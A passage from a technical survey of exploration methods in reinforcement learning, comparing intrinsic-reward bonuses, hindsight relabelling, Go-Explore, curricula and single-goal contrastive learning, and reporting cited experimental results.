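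This standard is strict because it is based on the worst case. The paper's prior gives probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, the probability that the alarm will ever ring is 1 in 1,025. On average, then, an agent that chose play soon knows almost as much, and it loses most when it has to act early or when a very late alarm would matter.

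Three common kinds of intrinsic reward nevertheless favour play:

- **Count-based bonuses.** The machine has four possible observations, and the agent gets 1/√(N + 1) for one that it has seen N times before. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, so the bonus shrinks quickly. Play lets the agent spread its observations over more types. Over 1,000 steps, inspection earns at most about 65 and the best play policy at least 85.
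- **Prediction error.** If the reward is the surprise of each observation in bits, the first action earns 2 bits on average in either mode. After that, the random colour earns 1 bit every time the display changes, however well the agent knows the rule. With inspection, the display earns nothing.
- **Empowerment.** The buttons control the digit, which gives the agent 1 bit of influence whenever the display is about to change. Once the display is off, the agent has no influence over anything it observes.

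Prediction error and empowerment favour play for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The display, like the noisy television, keeps rewarding the agent for randomness that teaches it nothing. The agents in Burda and colleagues' maze could leave the television, but an agent that makes a single wrong choice on the alarm machine loses the information for good.

### Rewards for changing beliefs

The agent can't earn any reward from the display if the reward depends on how much the agent's beliefs change. The paper tests four such rewards, each comparing the probabilities of the possible worlds before and after an observation. Information gain measures the change in bits, the Brier reward adds up the squared changes, the absolute reward adds up the absolute changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. With any discounting, all four favour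 inspection.

Without discounting and without a time limit, information gain and the Brier reward no longer distinguish between the modes. An agent that inspects gets 1 bit immediately and, on average, 1 more from when the alarm does or doesn't ring, while an agent that plays gets the same 2 bits from listening alone. Discounting breaks the tie because inspection provides information sooner.

The absolute and Hellinger rewards fail in another example, where the agent doesn't know four random bits. One action reveals all four at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The undiscounted totals are:

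| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The absolute reward gives the agent 1 each time it rules out half of the remaining possibilities, but less than 2 for ruling out all but one in a single step. The agent can therefore get more reward by learning slowly, even if it ends up knowing less. With a discount factor of 0.9 or more, an agent maximising either reward would still choose the three bits.

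Information gain and the Brier reward are safer. The paper proves that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some probability at the start, a strictly better way of exploring always earns a higher undiscounted total of either reward. But this requires a list of the possible worlds and exactly calculated probabilities for them, which no agent working from camera images has.

These results concern policies that maximise each reward exactly, and no agent was trained on the machine. A real agent would probably try both modes many times during training, so its training data would include inspection results even if its final policy always chose play.

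The machine also has no task reward. In Lidayan and colleagues' terms, knowing whether the alarm will ring has value only if it helps the agent earn more reward. A navigation agent may do well to ignore information about a wing of the building that can't contain the goal.

### Which bonus suits which maze

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared intrinsic rewards in simulated mazes where they could vary one feature at a time. A typical maze had 100 states, with corridors linking four rooms of 16 states each. Some mazes had a "sink", a room the agent could easily end up in from elsewhere, much as dying in Montezuma's Revenge sends the player back to the start. Others had a "source" room with shortcuts to many places, or a room where moves had random effects.

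The agents built a table of how each action moved them and planned with it, seeking only their intrinsic reward. The ranking of the rewards depended on the maze:

- In mazes with a sink, agents rewarded for novelty (rarely visited states) discovered new states fastest. Agents rewarded for surprise or information gain wanted to try every action, and many of those actions led into the sink.
- In mazes with a source room, information gain and surprise led to more accurate maps, because the agents had to return to that room often to learn all the shortcuts.
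- In mazes with a random room, agents rewarded for surprise ended up spending much of their time there.
- When the states outside the sink formed a single line, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states. When they branched like a tree, it was among the worst, because the agents overlooked side branches.

Agents seeking empowerment explored poorly everywhere. They could not predict what their actions would do in unfamiliar places, so they estimated that those places offered little control and stayed where they were.

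The best choice also depended on when the task reward appeared. If it was in the maze from the start, agents seeking information gain usually found it fastest. If it appeared after 2,000 steps in an unannounced place, agents seeking novelty did better because they kept visiting every part of the maze.

Gruaz and colleagues then combined the two, with 75% of the weight on information gain. Across 135 kinds of maze, the combination was nearly always close to the best of the six rewards they compared, both for exploring and for finding the task reward. A designer who knows little about the maze could start with this mixture. However, the result comes from agents with small tables and perfect memory, and may not carry over to neural networks.

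Choosing a bonus still requires some assumptions about the maze, such as whether mistakes send the agent back, whether paths branch, and whether some of what the agent sees is random. These assumptions require much less knowledge than a route does. A designer can often judge them from the type of environment, and the same judgement can apply to thousands of mazes, whereas each maze needs its own route.

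## Reaching distant goals with neither shaping nor a bonus

A designer who can't write a good shaping reward can leave the reward alone and change what the agent learns from a failed attempt, where its attempts start, or which goal it aims for. These methods are alternatives to rewarding exploration, while the argument for intrinsic rewards rests on the assumption that there are none. They also require some knowledge, but the designer rarely needs to know the route to the goal.

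### Relabelling a failure as a success

An agent that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, and its moves show how to get there. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) use this to let an agent learn from failed attempts. Their policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes both the state and a goal as input. After each attempt, the program stores the moves twice, once with the original goal and once with the place where the attempt ended as the goal.

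Suppose an agent in a corridor heads for cell 20 but stops at cell 4. Each move earns −1 unless it reaches the goal, so the original record contains only −1s. In the relabelled copy, the goal is cell 4, so the last move earns 0. The agent learns how to reach cell 4, and because the goal is an input to the network, some of what it learns may carry over to cell 5.

The designer needs a rule that identifies the goal each state achieves. In navigation, that goal is the agent's position. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from moves the agent made while pursuing a different goal, as DQN can.

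The researchers illustrate the benefit of relabelling with a task in which the agent flips one bit at a time to make a row of n bits match a target. DQN alone solved this for up to 13 bits, and DQN with relabelling solved it for up to 50. They argue that an exploration bonus wouldn't help, because even 40 bits have about a trillion combinations, too many to explore.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. With a sparse reward, the standard algorithm DDPG learned none of these tasks, and adding a count-based bonus led to some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, although half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper.

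The researchers then replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on the object's distance to the target. Some penalised the agent after every move for the remaining distance, and others rewarded it for reducing that distance. No agent trained with these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this is partly because success depends only on whether the object ends up close enough to the target, which isn't what these rewards measure. The rewards also penalise pushing the object the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch it, much as Trott and colleagues' agents learned never to switch on a pixel.

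This is weak evidence against potential-based shaping, because the distance rewards replaced the task reward instead of adding to it. A reward for reducing the distance is then almost pure shaping, which on its own favours no route over another. With γ = 0.98, the only guidance left is a penalty on each move equal to 2% of the remaining distance. But the researchers' broader point amounts to the circularity. They write that although every task has some reward that makes it easy, designing that reward may "not be much easier than directly scripting the policy".

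Relabelling doesn't send the agent anywhere new. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the agent still relies on random exploration to reach the task's own goals, which is less likely to succeed the farther away they are. This fits relabelling's poor results in Trott and colleagues' point maze.

### Returning to a place before exploring from it

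Exploration bonuses lead agents to new places, but Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argue in *Go-Explore* that the agents then have trouble getting back to them. They call one form of this problem detachment. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes. A bonus for new places draws it halfway through the western maze, until random moves take it into the eastern one, where it collects new bonuses. By the time it has used those up, it may have forgotten the way to the unexplored half of the western maze, and it has already collected the bonuses that once led there.

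An episodic bonus would restore the rewards along the way, but the researchers warn that the agent may then repeat the same cycle.

The other problem is derailment, in which the agent has learned the way back but its own random actions take it off course. If 5% of its moves are random and any random move ruins the attempt, it completes a 100-move route only 0.6% of the time.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the places it has reached, with the best route found to each. The program picks a place from the archive, usually favouring less visited ones, and returns the agent there without random moves. The agent starts exploring only after it arrives. The program then adds any new places or better routes to the archive. Visit counts can therefore influence where exploration starts, as they would with a bonus, but the program never adds them to the reward.

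In Atari games, a "place" is a group of similar screens. The first version shrank each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treated screens that then looked identical as the same place.

The method needs a way to return the agent to a state it has already reached. In a simulator, the program can restore a saved state, as in Mhammedi and Cohan's later search. A second stage trains a policy on the best routes, because a fixed sequence of actions may fail if the game varies even slightly. Where restoring isn't possible, a goal-conditioned policy can take the agent back, as Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *First return, then explore* (2020), but the agent has to learn that policy as it explores.

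In the 2020 experiments, the trained policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions. When the researchers defined places by the player's room and position, along with the level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge, the averages rose to about 1.7 million and 102,571. A better way of distinguishing places therefore raised scores substantially, even though it included no route.

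A simulated robot task allows a more direct comparison between Go-Explore and a bonus. The robot had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and got a reward only for doing so. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. An agent with a count-based bonus, using the same definition of places, found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used. The bonus agent never learned to grasp the object reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment. But only Go-Explore could return the simulator to saved states, so the result partly reflects that advantage.

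### Starting near the goal or in an easier room

A curriculum gives the agent easier versions of the task before the full one. In navigation, the designer can start the agent next to the goal and gradually move the starting point farther away.

Starting near the goal helps most when one mistake can ruin an attempt, as in the chain where a random agent had about a one-in-a-million chance of making 20 correct choices in a row. An agent that starts one move from the goal succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that move, it can start two moves away, where only the first choice depends on luck. If one success is enough to learn a move, all 20 stages take about 40 attempts on average.

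The designer has to know which states are near the goal and be able to place the agent in them. If moves are reversible, the agent can find these states by wandering away from the goal, so nobody needs to know the whole route.

Pocius, Isele and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Reward Shaping, Visual Hints, and Curriculum Learning*, compared curriculum learning and reward shaping in the video game Minecraft. They trained DQN agents on screen images in two stages, each using practice layout A or B, so the possible sequences were AA, AB, BA and BB. Some agents also got a shaping reward that fell as their Manhattan distance from the target grew, and some saw blue floor blocks as a visual hint. They trained one agent for each of the 16 combinations of sequence, shaping and hint, and tested each agent in 120 two-room layouts.

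They then measured how much each factor affected the agent's final distance from the target. The training sequence combined with the coloured floor had the largest effect, followed by the training sequence combined with the type of test room and by the training sequence alone. Shaping had a statistically significant effect only in combination with other factors. Pocius and colleagues conclude that designers of similar tasks should pay more attention to curricula and hints. They also cite a 2017 study by Florensa and colleagues, in which the starting point moved gradually away from the target and shaping did not improve results further.

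The Minecraft result is weaker than it sounds. About 90% of the variation in final distance remained unexplained. With only one agent per combination, a lucky training run could look like the effect of a good curriculum, and testing that agent in 120 rooms doesn't solve this. The analysis measures how strongly a factor affected the results, but not whether it helped. The shaping reward wasn't potential-based, so the comparison covers only one crude kind of shaping.

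### Always aiming for one hard goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found that an agent can learn to reach a distant goal by trying for that goal in every attempt, without any reward function, demonstrations or subgoals. This is surprising because a curriculum seems even more necessary when the agent gets no reward at all.

The method builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns which actions tend to lead to which later states. One network turns a state s and action a into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns a possible later state x into a vector ψ(x). The score f(s, a, x) is their dot product, so it is high when the vectors point in similar directions.

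To train the networks, the program picks a recorded move and a state x₁ that the agent reached later in the same attempt, with nearer states more likely. It mixes x₁ with states x₂ to x_N that followed other moves. It then adjusts the networks to increase

log [ exp f(s, a, x₁) / Σ exp f(s, a, xⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all N states. This is the log probability of picking the true later state out of the group. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the scores from drifting.) Jiang and colleagues' travel-time bonus learns its distances in a similar way.

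With enough data, the score approaches

log [ p(x | s, a) / p(x) ]

where p(x | s, a) is the probability of later reaching x after this move and p(x) is the average over all moves. If turning left makes the agent four times as likely as usual to reach a door, the score is log 4, about 1.39. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score for the goal it is pursuing.

In earlier versions of the method, a person had to provide a range of goals, from easy to hard, for the agent to pursue. Liu and colleagues always send the agent towards a single hard goal when collecting experience, though the policy still trains on many goals. They expected this to work badly, because the scores for a goal that the agent has never reached should be meaningless.

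They tested the method on a spiral maze and three robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each. A random agent never succeeded at any of them:

| Task | Episodes the random agent tried | Episodes before the first success with a single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Cross a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

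The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, all before its first success. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less. Agents given the single goal did much better on all four tasks than agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people.

The researchers compared this with SAC, a standard algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. SAC rarely reached any of the goals, whether it used a sparse reward, a sparse reward with relabelling, or a dense shaping reward. The dense reward was based on distance for the maze and on hand-designed formulas for the robot tasks. The agents learned to collect more of it, but this seldom led them to the goal. The comparison didn't include any curiosity or count-based bonuses.

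In a maze, the contrastive agent needs the goal's coordinates, the same information that a straight-line reward requires. It does much better than an agent trained on that reward because it learns from experience which places lead to which others.

### Why aiming at a goal leads to exploration

At first, Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the agent explored. They found that the method depended on the two separate lists of numbers, and worked much less well when a single network calculated the score directly from the state, action and goal.

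Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. Under a simplifying assumption about how the networks learn, an agent that maximises the contrastive score also maximises a hidden reward of

ψ(s) · ψ(g)

for each state s it passes through, where g is the goal. This reward is high when the network represents a state as similar to the goal.

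Before training, the network represents all states with almost identical vectors, so every place looks like the goal. Training then has to distinguish the states that the agent visits. The component that their vectors share with the goal's doesn't help with this, and it limits the size of the components that do, because every vector has length 1 in the analysis. A vector with a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction has only √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 left for everything else. Training therefore removes the shared component, and the hidden reward for visited places falls towards zero. Unvisited places still look like the goal, so the agent goes there next. Once it reaches the goal, training makes the vectors for states along the successful route more similar to the goal's, and the agent repeats that route.

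This is much like the optimistic table that Koenig and Simmons studied, where every untried action looked as good as reaching the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues make a similar comparison with R-max.

They tested the explanation by changing the representations directly. In a four-room maze, they gave one patch of floor the same representation as the goal, and the agent often detoured to it even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided that room and found another way.

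They also replaced the neural networks with a table that stored a short list of numbers for each state, and the agent still explored well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When the table instead stored a separate similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Good exploration therefore seems to depend on compact representations rather than on neural networks.

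The mechanism isn't completely reliable. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent a maze goal that it couldn't reach, it headed towards the goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. Bastankhah and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience the method needs, and in the worst case the agent may have to search every state.

If this explanation is right, the agent does have an intrinsic reward, which fades as the agent explores and later guides it like a learned potential, but the designer doesn't have to write the reward or choose its weight. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) makes the connection explicit by turning a contrastive model's scores into an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves whose later states the model matches poorly.

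### Deeper networks and longer routes

The agent also needs a network that can represent the layout. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents using networks with up to 1,024 layers, whereas most reinforcement learning uses two to five. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time the agent spent near the goal by two to five on robot-arm tasks and by more than 20 for a four-legged "ant" in two long mazes.

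Performance often jumped at a certain network depth instead of rising steadily. In one maze, the ant first had to move away from the goal to get around a wall. A network with 4 layers gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even if they were on the wrong side of the wall, while one with 64 layers gave scores that followed the route. A network that is too small can therefore mislead the ant in the same way as a reward based on straight-line distance, even though it was never given that distance.

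To separate better exploration from better learning, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow, so a larger network couldn't make up for experience that covered too little of the maze.

These agents trained on a range of goals, so the results don't show how depth affects exploration towards a single goal. Greater depth did little or nothing for SAC and similar algorithms, or for contrastive agents that learned only from a fixed set of recorded data.

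*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary contrastive agents had low success rates on long tasks, even when training gave more weight to distant states. The paper's method, C-Slerp, adds waypoints. It places the representations of the current state and the goal on a sphere and calculates evenly spaced points between them, allowing for the direction of travel. It uses more waypoints when the goal is farther away, and has the agent head for the farthest one it seems able to reach.

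With C-Slerp, agents learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without any reward. Neither the curiosity module ICM nor random network distillation produced any successes on the eight-cube task in a billion steps. A fixed number of waypoints led to little progress on that task. Park and colleagues also tested two ant mazes in which the only goal was at the farthest point. C-Slerp had the highest success rate, and of the five other methods, only ordinary contrastive learning and a planner that searches a graph of landmarks ever succeeded.

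*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and Xu, 2026) shows that contrastive learning overestimates the chance of reaching a goal when a failure, such as stepping into lava in a maze, ends the episode. Training uses the states the agent reached before failing but doesn't account for the future that the failure cut off, so the agent may learn to repeat unsafe actions. The paper's correction requires only a signal that the episode ended in failure.

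The designer still has to describe the goal. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) contrasts this "goal engineering" with reward engineering. In a maze, a pair of coordinates may be enough, but a robot looking for a television in an unfamiliar home needs a more general description of success, because its final position isn't known in advance.
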